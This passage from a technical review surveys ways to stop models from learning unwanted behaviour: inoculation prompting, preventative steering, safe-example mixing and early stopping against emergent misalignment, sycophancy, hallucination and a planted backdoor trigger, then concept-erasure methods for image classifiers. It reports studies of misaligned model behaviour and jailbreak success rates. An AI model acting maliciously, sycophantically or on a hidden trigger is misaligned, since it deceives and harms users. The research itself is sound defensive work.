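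Part of the benefit may come from the model tying what it learns to the exact prompt it saw in training. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, point out that this can happen with anything the model learns, so wanted behaviour also weakens when the prompt is gone. In the experiments by Grant and colleagues, neutral prompts left 95% of the trait in place, so an arbitrary cue was not enough to suppress it. But changing the standing instruction between training and testing lowered the steered model's evil score from 33.3 to 4.8, which suggests that some of what it learned was tied to the training context.

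Riché and Warncke recommend rephrasing the inoculation prompt from one example to the next, which reduces this effect but also weakens the defence. Grant and colleagues measured an evil score of 1.7 with one fixed prompt, 31.6 when they drew from three prompts and 75.7 when they drew from ten.

### Wanted lessons can disappear too

To measure how much a defence also blocks learning it should allow, Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters. Writing in capitals is harmless, so a selective defence would let the model learn that style while blocking the malice.

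| Defence during training | Evil score | Capital letters in replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| Steering, ε = 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| Steering, ε = 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| Steering, ε = 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |
| Inoculation, three prompts | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| Inoculation, one prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |

Neither method removed nearly all of the malice without also losing most of the capitals. But the loss depends on the training recipe. When the team used Tan and colleagues' settings, one fixed prompt kept 39% of the capitals and 10% of the evil score.

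Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, reduce this loss with a small set of examples that show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. These make up 5% of the training set. The researchers repeat them until they fill 25% of the training, pair them with varied ordinary prompts, and give the inoculation prompt only to the remaining examples. In six combinations of model and trait, this kept more of the wanted behaviour on average than inoculating every example, and less of the unwanted behaviour appeared under ordinary prompts. The repetition explains only part of the gain, because a control with the same repeated examples and the inoculation prompt on all of them did worse on both measures.

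When the team put bad examples into the clean set, the unwanted behaviour increased substantially, but inoculating clean examples by mistake had little effect on it. Developers should therefore inoculate any example they are unsure of.

### Learning new facts without learning to invent them

In the most direct comparison of early and late steering, *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended. Even though such facts are accurate, training on them can make a model more likely to hallucinate, or state things it does not know, because it previously had no more basis for stating them than for stating invented ones.

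The researchers wrote each fact as 20 questions and answers, fine-tuned the model on them and tested it with a new phrasing. They rated hallucination from 0 to 100 on separate questions, where the original model scored about 20. They applied both kinds of steering to all layers at a range of strengths. The table shows the strength at which each kind brought hallucination back to about 20.

| Method | Strength | Accuracy on new facts |
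|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | about 6% |
| Plain fine-tuning | – | 93% |
| Preventative steering | 1.25 | 79% |
| Steering at use | 2.0 | 37% |

The model recalled about 140 fewer of the 1,000 facts with preventative steering and about 560 fewer with steering at use. Steering at use also substantially reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while preventative steering largely preserved it.

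Both methods reached the same level of hallucination, so the gap is good evidence for acting early in this case. A likely reason for it is that recalling a recently learned fact and inventing one use overlapping directions, so subtracting the hallucination direction from the finished model suppresses both. During training, the weights can still adapt to the steering and store the facts in another way.

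The result comes from one small model, though, and the late method was global suppression, so it doesn't show how a conditional correction would compare. A loss of 14 points would also matter to a developer who wanted to teach the model the facts.

Preventative steering also reduced hallucination much less in other experiments. Grant and colleagues trained the same model on answers full of made-up claims and steered one layer. Even at ε = 9, the hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0, while inoculation prompts lowered it to 60.7. Chen and Arditi steered every layer and trained on true statements, and either difference could explain their better result.

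### Changes in refusal that knowledge tests miss

MMLU measures what a model knows, so scores can stay level while other behaviour changes. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers and steered one layer at strengths from 0 to 3. They measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. The table gives the success rate of attacks from HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, and how much of the trait remained at full steering strength.

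| Training data | Model | Attack success, unsteered | Attack success, strength 3 | Trait left at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

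MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength changed, and the answers stayed coherent. But steering against hallucination changed refusal far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the change in refusal was an improvement, probably because the hallucinated answers had weakened refusal and steering counteracted this.

Steering against sycophancy had smaller, inconsistent effects. On Qwen2.5-14B, it did not change the HarmBench results, but compliance with unsafe requests from another collection, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. All the requests in these tests were unsafe, so the falling attack rates do not show whether the models also began to refuse harmless requests.

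Tang and colleagues also tried steering during use, which reduced both traits to below 6% on every model. However, they applied it to the original models, which showed the traits in only 4% to 34% of cases, while the fine-tuned models started at 89% to 100%. Unlike Chen and Arditi, they did not compare the two methods at equal levels of the trait, so this result does not show that steering during use works better. Each result also comes from a single training run.

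### Mixing in safe examples

Developers can also add good examples to the training data instead of changing the activations or prompts. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) mixed ordinary helpful answers, equal to 5% of the original data, into four harmful datasets: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice.

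They first chose the helpful answers at random, and then chose those that a misaligned model finds much harder to predict than an aligned one does. If L is the average loss on an answer, its score is

s = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + a small constant)

The best-scoring answers included many refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so the team filtered those out.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the four datasets. "General harm" is the share of harmful answers to unrelated questions. "Task learned" is the share of harmful answers in the domain of the training data. A high figure is good for this second measure because it shows that the method still lets a model learn what its data contain.

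| Method | General harm | Task learned | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Random safe examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Selected safe examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |
| Penalty for drifting from the original model | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |

Selected safe examples did almost as well as steering against general harm and did not interfere with the task, although they left more answers incoherent. The penalty in the last row, which discourages the model from changing its output probabilities, can also block harmless learning. Plain fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on invented arithmetic tasks in which the operators swap meanings, but training with the penalty reached at most 1%.

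Steering has a more serious weakness in reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own answers and learns from the rewards they receive. On a set of maths problems, reinforcement learning raised a smaller model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. With the evil vector added during training, accuracy was 66% at low strength and 38% at the strength used in the other experiments. The vector probably spoiled the attempts the model was supposed to learn from. Random safe examples and inoculation prompting left accuracy at 91%.

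### Stopping before the side effect appears

If a model learns its task before it picks up the unwanted behaviour, developers can stop training in between. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) fine-tuned each of 12 open models on insecure code twice, saving copies during training, and trained matching models on secure code. They counted a saved copy as safe if it was not significantly more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code.

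Misalignment appeared in seven of the runs. In these runs, the last safe copy of the model had learned 93% of the task on average. Five of the seven copies had learned at least 90%, and the other two had learned 75% and 87%. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, was safe after 8 of 40 training steps, when it had learned 93% of the task in one run and all of it in the other.

Early stopping failed when the task and the side effect were closely related. When the researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, on average after 39% of the training. No safe copy had learned 90% of the task. In two runs on insecure code, too, the model lost truthfulness before it had learned more than 6% of the task.

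People who fine-tune a commercial model through its maker's service often cannot save copies of it during training. For GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut the learning rate, the size of each training step, to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

Early stopping is less promising for simple spurious cues in images, because networks tend to learn these first. If training stops early, the classifier may have learned the patch and little about the lesion.

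### What developers must know in advance

Preventative steering and inoculation prompting both require developers to name the trait, and usually the model must already be able to show it. The description can be fairly general. Tan and colleagues used a single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to counter misalignment from three datasets, one of which contained only unusual tastes in art and music. They also blocked a planted trigger without knowing what it was or which examples contained it, by telling the model that it behaves badly when the prompt contains "an unusual token". Instructions that did not mention a trigger were much less effective.

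Developers could therefore defend against a list of common unwanted traits as a precaution. Chen and Arditi found that preventative steering on harmless medical data had a negligible effect on MMLU scores, and Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when they inoculated clean data. But these tests would not detect the loss of a wanted style or habit, as happened with the capital letters.

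Grant and colleagues suggest measuring, before training, whether a vector turns C negative on the training data, which takes little compute. This check correctly predicted that the evil vector would also protect against sycophancy and that the sycophancy vector would not protect against evil. It failed for hallucination, where C turned negative but the model learned the trait anyway.

Selecting safe examples requires no description of the trait, but it requires models that have already gone wrong in a similar way. The similarity can be loose. Kaczér and colleagues chose the safe examples for training on insecure code by using models trained on bad medical, legal and security advice. Early stopping requires a test that detects the side effect. Schreiber and Goldstein's version also requires a clean version of the training data for comparison.

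Developers who do not know what to look for can search the data for suspicious examples, but that will not reveal a habit that appears in none of the examples, such as inventing facts. To block such a habit, they would have to fine-tune the model once without a defence, study what changed, and then train again from the original weights.

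## Suppressing the artifact on every input

Developers who cannot retrain a model can remove the artifact from its activations each time it runs. Global suppression does this for every input, whether or not it contains the artifact.

The standard method for image classifiers is projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC), which Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. It needs access to the network's inner activations and some images with and without the artifact, but no further training.

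### The projection

P-ClArC has four steps.

1. Choose a layer and record its activations for artifact samples and clean samples.
2. Estimate the artifact's direction v and scale it to length one.
3. Compute z, the average activation of the clean samples.
4. Whenever the network runs, replace the activations a with h(a) and pass the result to the rest of the network:

h(a) = a − v vᵀ(a − z)

The term vᵀ(a − z) is the distance along v between the input and the average clean sample. Subtracting this distance along v moves every input to the average clean sample's position in that direction and leaves all directions at right angles to v unchanged.

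Bareeva and colleagues derive the formula as the smallest change that achieves this. They look for the point p closest to a that satisfies vᵀ(p − z) = 0, which means minimising

½ ‖p − a‖² + λ vᵀ(p − z)

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = a − λv. Since vᵀv = 1, substituting this into the condition gives λ = vᵀ(a − z), and substituting λ back into p gives the formula.

For several artifacts, the directions become the columns of a matrix V, and z becomes the average over samples that contain none of the artifacts:

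h(a) = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z)

The inverse in the middle corrects for overlap between the artifacts' directions. Each independent direction removes one dimension in which inputs can differ.

The correction need not slow the network down. If the next layer computes wᵀa + b, Anders and colleagues show that developers can get the same result by storing new weights:

w′ = (I − v vᵀ)w and b′ = b + wᵀv vᵀz

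Global suppression is therefore equivalent to a small edit of the weights and requires no training. A-ClArC, a related method from the same paper, does continue training the model. Conditional suppression cannot be built into fixed weights this way because it treats different inputs differently.

### Which direction to remove

Developers can take v from the weights of a linear classifier that detects the artifact, as Anders and colleagues did, or from the difference between average activations with and without the artifact. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) write the two methods as regressions in opposite directions. Let t contain a label for each image, +1 with the artifact and −1 without it, and let each row of Z contain the activations for one image.

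- Classifier-based direction: minimise ‖t − Zw − b‖² + ‖w‖²
- Pattern-based direction: minimise ‖Z − t wᵀ − b‖²

The classifier-based version predicts the label from the activations, while the pattern-based version predicts the activations from the label. The pattern-based solution points along the difference between the average activations for the two labels.

A small example shows why the results differ. Suppose a layer has two units, and skin images differ only in lesion size, n, and in whether they contain a patch (q = 1) or not (q = 0), with size and patch unrelated. A "mixed unit" outputs n + q and a "lesion unit" outputs n. The best patch detector subtracts the lesion unit's output from the mixed unit's, since (n + q) − n = q, so its weights point along (1, −1). But adding a patch to an image changes the activations by (1, 0). The detector uses the lesion unit only to cancel out the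 lesion's size.

If developers remove the detector's direction, the activations (n + q, n) become (n + q/2, n + q/2). Half of the patch's effect stays in the mixed unit, and the other half moves into the lesion unit, which previously had none.

Bareeva and colleagues tested both kinds of direction on real networks. They created pairs of images that differed only in an inserted artifact, such as the green box in the bird pictures or a bright reflection on a skin image. They then compared the change in activations within each pair with the estimated direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They estimated the direction both from such pairs and from ordinary images in the dataset.

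| Network and artifact | Classifier, pairs | Pattern, pairs | Classifier, ordinary images | Pattern, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, green box | 0.101 | 0.824 | 0.042 | 0.563 |
| ResNet18, reflection | 0.343 | 0.617 | 0.328 | 0.469 |
| VGG16, reflection | 0.180 | 0.919 | 0.430 | 0.885 |
| EfficientNet-B0, reflection | 0.093 | 0.655 | 0.424 | 0.332 |
| EfficientNet-B0, band-aid | 0.054 | 0.454 | 0.080 | −0.077 |

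With paired images, identical except for the artifact, the pattern-based direction was closer to the real change than the classifier-based direction for every network and artifact tested. With ordinary images, it did worse than the classifier-based direction for all three skin artifacts in EfficientNet-B0, and for the band-aid it was almost at right angles to the real change. Developers who cannot insert the artifact into clean images therefore risk removing the wrong direction and have no pairs to check it against.

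These scores also indicate how much of the artifact the projection can remove. If the change has cosine similarity c with v, the projection leaves √(1 − c²) of the change's length. For the green box in ResNet18, that is about 57% with the pattern-based direction and over 99% with the classifier-based one. For the reflection, it is about 79% and 94%. Some of what remains for the green box comes from the box hiding part of the bird, such as its beak, rather than from the artifact itself.

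### When other concepts share the direction

P-ClArC assumes that adding the artifact to an image moves its activations along v, and that every other concept lies at right angles to v. If both assumptions hold, all clean samples have nearly the same position along v, so the distance vᵀ(a − z) is close to zero for each of them and the correction leaves them almost unchanged. Anders and colleagues call the second assumption strong.

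If it fails, clean samples suffer. Suppose that the clean average z is 0, that a useful concept lies along the first axis, and that the artifact's direction is v = (0.8, 0.6). A clean sample at a = (2, 0) contains the useful concept and no artifact. Its distance along v is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so

h(a) = (2, 0) − 1.6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.72, −0.96)

The useful coordinate has fallen from 2 to 0.72. If θ is the angle between v and the useful direction, it shrinks by the factor

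1 − cos²θ = 1 − 0.64 = 0.36

The sample's value on the second axis has also changed from 0 to −0.96. If the head detected the concept only above a value of 1, it would now miss the concept. Slight overlap removes little of the useful signal because the cosine is squared. A cosine of 0.3 removes 9%, while a cosine of 0.9 removes 81%.

Bareeva and colleagues checked whether clean samples all have the same position along v. In the ResNet18 trained on bird images with a planted green box, the positions of 500 randomly chosen clean samples varied considerably, and clean birds of class 1 lay particularly far along v. The network had learned to predict class 1 from the box, and the direction for the box overlapped with the features of class 1. Suppressing the box therefore pushed ordinary class 1 birds towards class 0, often across the decision boundary.

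In the skin network, the clean images furthest along the "reflection" direction showed pale skin or white patches. These look somewhat like reflections, but they may also matter for the diagnosis. The directions for band-aids and skin markers also overlapped with the average features of several diagnoses.

The overlap was strongest in an EfficientNet-B0 trained on ten classes of birds, with ten different background objects as shortcuts for class 0. Of the 100 cosines between each object's direction and each class's average features, 36 were at least 0.5 in absolute value, and the largest was 0.90. Suppressing all ten objects reduced accuracy on clean images from 86.6% to 10.7%, close to chance.

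That largest cosine was between one of the objects and class 2, although the objects had appeared only in pictures of class 0. An artifact can therefore overlap with classes it never appeared with, so developers cannot tell which classes are at risk just from where the artifact occurs in the data.

The choice of layer may explain some of the overlap. Anders and colleagues recommend the layer that represents the artifact most distinctly, whereas Bareeva and colleagues always used the last convolutional layer, where the network has already mostly turned features into classes.

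### Removing a concept with less damage

The theory of this problem is more developed in research on language models. The usual aim there is to remove a concept such as gender from the activations so that no linear classifier can detect it.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from 2020, trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, removes the classifier's direction from the activations, and repeats this until no linear classifier succeeds. In the two-unit example, the first round leaves n + q/2 in both units. A new classifier can still partly detect the patch from that, so INLP also removes the remaining direction, which erases all information about the lesion's size.

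Abhinav Kumar, Chenhao Tan and Amit Sharma proved in 2022 that INLP can remove features that the task needs. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) reports that Kumar and his colleagues showed, in theory and in experiments, that this damage extends to useful features at right angles to the concept. This is worse than the harm in the P-ClArC calculation, which came only from overlap.

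Belrose and colleagues then found a simpler condition for success. No linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average activation is the same for inputs with the concept and inputs without it. This is because, for the usual (convex) measures of loss, a linear classifier can do no better on the real inputs than it would if each were replaced by the average of its group. If the averages are equal, the replaced inputs are all identical, so the classifier can only make the same guess for each.

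Removing one direction is therefore enough for a single artifact, provided that this direction is the difference between the averages. P-ClArC meets this condition on the data used to estimate the direction when the direction is pattern-based, but generally not when it is classifier-based.

Many projections meet the condition, and least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) is the one that changes the activations least on average. It first whitens the activations, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions and are uncorrelated. It then removes the part associated with the concept and reverses the whitening. For a single artifact, the formula reduces to

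r(a) = a − δ wᵀ(a − μ) / (wᵀδ), with w = Σ⁻¹δ

Here μ is the average of all activations, Σ is their covariance matrix, and δ is the covariance between the activations and the artifact label. δ gives the pattern-based direction, and w gives the direction of a least-squares classifier. LEACE uses w to measure how much of the artifact an input contains, then subtracts that amount along δ. P-ClArC uses v for both steps. The table shows what each method does to the two-unit example.

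| Method | Mixed unit (originally n + q) | Lesion unit (originally n) |
|---|---|---|
| P-ClArC, classifier-based direction | n + q/2 | n + q/2 |
| P-ClArC, pattern-based direction | average of n | n |
| INLP, two rounds | 0 | 0 |
| LEACE | n + average of q | n |

P-ClArC with the pattern-based direction removes the patch completely, but it also removes the lesion's size from the mixed unit. LEACE adds only a constant and recovers the size from the lesion unit, which it can do only because that unit contains the same information.

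Belrose and colleagues removed gender information from the activations of BERT, an older language model, as it processed short biographies. A classifier's accuracy at predicting people's professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the classifier to the changed activations, its accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158.

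They also removed information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT's activations. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, but a classifier could still detect some of the information.

The team also applied LEACE to every layer of seven newer language models and compared it with spectral attribute removal (SAL), a similar method that ignores correlations between features. For a single yes-or-no concept, SAL removes the same direction as pattern-based P-ClArC. Models need part-of-speech information to predict text, so removing it was bound to increase the loss. For LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. All seven models predicted text worse with SAL than a baseline that uses only token frequencies, but four still did better than that baseline with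 LEACE. Much of the damage from simple projection is therefore avoidable, at least in language models.

### When the artifact predicts the right answer

Some loss is unavoidable even for a perfect method. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) considers transformed activations Z that contain no information at all about a concept A. Under simplifying assumptions, such as a finite number of possible activations, the information that Z retains about the original activations X is limited by

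I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. If the artifact is either present or absent, this is at most one bit less than all the information in X, so the total necessary loss is small. However, according to the paper, there may be no method that reaches the bound for a particular dataset.

But even one bit of information matters if the task depends on it. In the skin archive, only benign images contain patches, so a malignant diagnosis implies that the image has no patch. Activations that perfectly encode the diagnosis would therefore contain some information about the patch, and no method can remove all of it on this dataset while leaving the diagnosis intact. Developers can avoid the conflict by estimating the direction from images in which the artifact and the class are unrelated, for example by inserting patches into copies of clean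 images.

When such images are not available, developers can explicitly protect the task. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, do this with SPLINCE, which an earlier version of the paper calls SPLICE. Like LEACE, it looks for the projection P that changes the activations least, but with two conditions:

P Σ_xz = 0 and P Σ_xy = Σ_xy

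The first condition removes the covariance between the activations x and the unwanted concept z, while the second preserves their covariance with the task label y. Both conditions can hold only if the concept and the task lie along different directions.

Holstege and colleagues also prove that if developers refit the last layer without regularisation after the projection, all projections that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions, because the new layer can compensate for any other difference between them. SPLINCE's protection can therefore help only if developers keep the existing last layer, as in P-ClArC, or refit it with regularisation.

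The team tested the existing-head case on three Llama language models, using sentences about people in various professions. They wanted to stop the models from using stereotypes, such as plumbers being men, while preserving facts, such as a waitress being a woman. The table shows how many times more likely "he" becomes, relative to "she", when a profession's stereotype score or factual score rises by one unit. A value of 1 means no effect.

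| Model | Effect measured | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Fact | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | Fact | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fact | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

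All three methods removed most of the stereotype effect, and the factual effect was strongest after SPLINCE. But in both Llama 2 models, SPLINCE made the factual effect more than 50% stronger than it was originally, while LEACE kept it closer to its original value. Preserving the covariance with a label evidently does not always preserve the model's behaviour. Something similar happened when the researchers used SPLINCE on photographs of faces to remove smiling while protecting glasses. It darkened the area around the eyes of people with glasses and often lightened it for people without them.

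Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLINCE can distort the activations more than LEACE, that it sometimes fails in a model's middle layers, and that they have no theory of when it will do better. The method also protects only the task the developers specify.

All of these methods prevent linear classifiers from detecting the concept, but a non-linear classifier may still detect it. This matters for suppression at an inner layer, because the layers after it are usually non-linear and may use whatever traces of the concept remain.

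### Turning the direction away from other concepts

Erogullari and colleagues change the direction instead of the projection. They estimate the directions of many concepts together and penalise any overlap between them:

L = L_CAV + α ‖C Cᵀ − I‖²

L_CAV is the pattern-based objective, and each row of C is one concept's direction. C Cᵀ contains the overlaps between all pairs of directions, and it equals the identity matrix I if every direction has length one and is at right angles to all the others. With α = 0, the method gives the ordinary directions. If α is very large, the directions are at right angles but no longer correspond to their concepts, so the researchers monitor how well each direction still separates images with its concept from images without it.

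They tested this on celebrity faces with labels for 40 attributes. Some attributes often occur together, such as beards and neckties, so their ordinary directions overlap. After 300 rounds of adjustment, the directions were almost exactly at right angles to each other, and most still separated their concepts about as well as before. Some changed more; for example, the direction for "pale skin" improved, while the one for "young" got worse.

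To test shortcut suppression, the team trained a network to recognise blond hair. They added a timestamp to 40% of the blond images and 0.5% of the others, so that the network would learn it as a shortcut. They also added a white box to 50% of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without, to entangle the two. With the ordinary timestamp direction, P-ClArC only slightly improved accuracy on test images that all had timestamps and considerably reduced accuracy on clean images. With the adjusted direction, the network performed well on both sets of images.

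The result is promising, but the experiment favours the method. The box and the timestamp overlapped at least partly because they occurred together in the images used to estimate the directions. Adjustment can correct such an error in the estimate, but it cannot change how the network represents the concepts. In the earlier calculation, the artifact actually moved activations along (0.8, 0.6). If developers turn v to (0, 1), at right angles to the useful concept, the projection no longer changes clean samples on the first axis. But it now removes only the 0.6 component of the artifact's shift and leaves the 0.8 component, which lies entirely along the useful concept.

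Bareeva and colleagues estimated their directions from pairs that differed only in the inserted artifact and still found strong overlap. Much of the overlap in those networks was therefore probably real, so turning the direction would remove less of the artifact. The method also needs labels for every concept that developers want to protect.

### Whether overlap predicts the damage

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (August 2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues tested whether overlap between directions predicts side effects in language models. They defined 67 behaviours, such as being concise, showing empathy or detecting harmful intent, and computed a pattern-based direction for each. They then steered three models along every direction that reliably changed the behaviour it was computed for, 47 to 52 per model, and had another language model rate the answers for all 67 behaviours.

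Steering had statistically significant side effects in 33% to 50% of the pairs of behaviours tested, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for a random direction.

Overlap between directions, measured by cosine similarity, predicted these side effects poorly. On behaviours held out from the fitting, it explained 6% of the variation in side effects in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen2.5-7B. The best of several refined measures explained 23%, but the researchers could not have known in advance which measure would work best for each model.

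Part of the reason is that side effects are not symmetrical. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18% to 26% of the pairs with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs. Cosine similarity is the same whichever behaviour comes first, so it must predict the wrong sign for one of the two effects in every such pair.

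Ong and colleagues got better forecasts by considering what the later layers do with a change. They fitted a linear map W that predicts the activations four or five layers further on, and a probe r_j that detects behaviour j there. Their forecast for the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

M̂_ij = ⟨W v_i, r_j⟩

As in LEACE, one direction describes the change and a different one detects the concept. For the strongest predicted effects, the forecast was right about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common outcome. The forecast was less useful for predicting the size of an effect, which depended mostly on how easily the affected behaviour changes in general.

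The study also casts doubt on orthogonalized directions as a general solution. It cites earlier work in which making steering directions orthogonal did not stop them from interfering with each other. It also found that a low cosine similarity with the direction for refusing harmful requests was no evidence that steering would leave refusal intact.

The results from Ong and colleagues undermine the inference that overlap at one layer will damage the output. The P-ClArC calculation is still correct about the layer where the projection takes place. But Ong and colleagues added directions instead of projecting them out, and they studied language models, not image classifiers. Their ratings also depend on a language model's judgement, and a human rater's rankings agreed closely with it for only four of the 15 behaviours they checked.

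For a small correction, the change in a classifier's output f̃ on a clean sample is approximately

−vᵀ(a − z) × (slope of f̃ along v)

The damage thus depends on how far the sample is from the clean average along v and how strongly the rest of the network reacts to movement in that direction. Bareeva and colleagues' measurements of clean samples concern the distance. A cosine between two concept directions does not directly give either quantity. Developers of an image classifier do not need to forecast the damage, since they can run the corrected network on clean images and count the new mistakes. Measuring side effects directly is harder for a language model with many behaviours to check, and Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 generated answers per model to do so.

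## Suppressing the artifact only where it appears

Global suppression changes every input, including clean samples, which usually far outnumber artifact samples. Bareeva and colleagues propose conditional suppression to avoid most of the resulting damage.

### The argument for a condition

In one example, a network recognises horses partly by the hurdles in many horse pictures. Hurdles look striped, so the network's direction for "hurdle" overlaps with its direction for "stripes". If developers suppress the hurdle direction in every image, they also weaken the evidence for stripes, which the network needs to tell zebras from horses. They can instead suppress it only when the network predicts "horse" and the image contains a hurdle, which leaves the network's processing of a zebra picture unchanged.

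The example contains two problems. The first is entanglement, which developers might reduce by estimating the hurdle direction better. The second would remain even if all the directions were at right angles, because a feature can be an artifact for one class and good evidence for another, as stripes are for horses and zebras. A projection applied identically to every image would remove the stripes for zebras too, while a correction that depends on the predicted class can remove them only for horses.

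A condition determines which inputs to correct, but it does not make the correction more precise. If a zebra stands behind a hurdle and the network first classifies it as a horse, the picture meets the condition, and the correction weakens the stripes that the network needs to recognize the zebra. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that suppression can still alter valid concepts in samples that contain the artifact.

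### Two passes through the network

Their method, reactive class artifact compensation (R-ClArC), adds a condition to P-ClArC. It has four steps.

1. Run the network on the input x and record its activations a and its predicted class.
2. Compute r(x), the set of artifacts to suppress in this input.
3. If the set is empty, keep the original prediction.
4. Otherwise, apply the P-ClArC projection h to a, using only the directions of the artifacts in r(x), and run the head again on the result.

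In symbols, the corrected activations are

h_r(a) = h(a, r(x)) if r(x) contains any artifacts, and a if it does not

Bareeva and colleagues tested two ways of computing r(x). For the class condition, developers list the classes R_c that each artifact c accompanies in the training data:

r(x) = {c : the predicted class of x is in R_c}

For the artifact condition, they train a detector t_c for each artifact, which outputs 1 if it finds the artifact and 0 if it does not:

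r(x) = {c : t_c(x) = 1}

They also tested a combination that requires both conditions. The class condition needs no detector. The detectors in these experiments were linear classifiers on the activations of the last convolutional layer, where the projection is also applied. The second pass therefore covers only the final layers and takes little compute.

The paper describes three more specific conditions but does not test them. Developers could suppress an artifact only if a heatmap shows that it contributed to the prediction, only if the input belongs to a cluster of images that the network classifies using a known bad strategy, or only if a human expert decides that they should.

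### Skin images

The skin-lesion networks distinguish eight diagnoses. The team corrected them for band-aids, skin markers and reflections, artifacts that occur naturally in the archive. The class condition linked band-aids and skin markers with ordinary moles, and skin markers and reflections with benign keratosis, another harmless growth. The table shows percentage accuracy on clean images.

| Network | Uncorrected | Global | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both |
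|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| VGG16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 | 83.5 | 84.4 |

On every network, conditional suppression avoided most of the damage that global suppression caused. That damage was worse than is clear from the accuracies alone. With global suppression, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy and F1 score, which weights each diagnosis equally, exactly match those of a network that gives every lesion the same diagnosis.

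Preserving clean accuracy does not show that the correction works, though, because a condition that no input met would also preserve it while leaving the artifact in place. Bareeva and colleagues therefore also measured artifact relevance, the share of a heatmap's relevance that falls on the artifact. On ResNet18, it fell from 9.1% to 8.2% with global suppression and to between 8.3% and 8.6% with the conditional versions. On VGG16, it fell from 18.3% to 15.1% with global suppression, to 14.5% with the class condition and to about 17% with the other two. Conditional suppression thus kept some or all of the reduction, which was modest even with global suppression.

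Accuracy on artifact samples changed differently across the models. ResNet18 stayed at 80.4% with global suppression and reached at most 82.1% with conditional suppression. VGG16 rose from 78.6% to as much as 83.9%, but EfficientNet-B0 fell from 83.9% to about 60% with every version of the correction. These percentages are consistent with a test set containing only 56 artifact images, so ResNet18 gained at most one correct image and VGG16 at most three, while EfficientNet-B0 lost 13 or 14. Part of that loss may come from removing a cue that usually points to the right diagnosis.

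### Birds with a planted trigger

The synthetic birds are a harder test because the artifact there leads to the wrong answer. The networks distinguish two classes of birds and have learned to predict class 1 whenever an image contains a green box, but all the test birds with a box belong to class 0. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent, first on clean birds and then on birds with the box.

| Network | Uncorrected | Global | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both |
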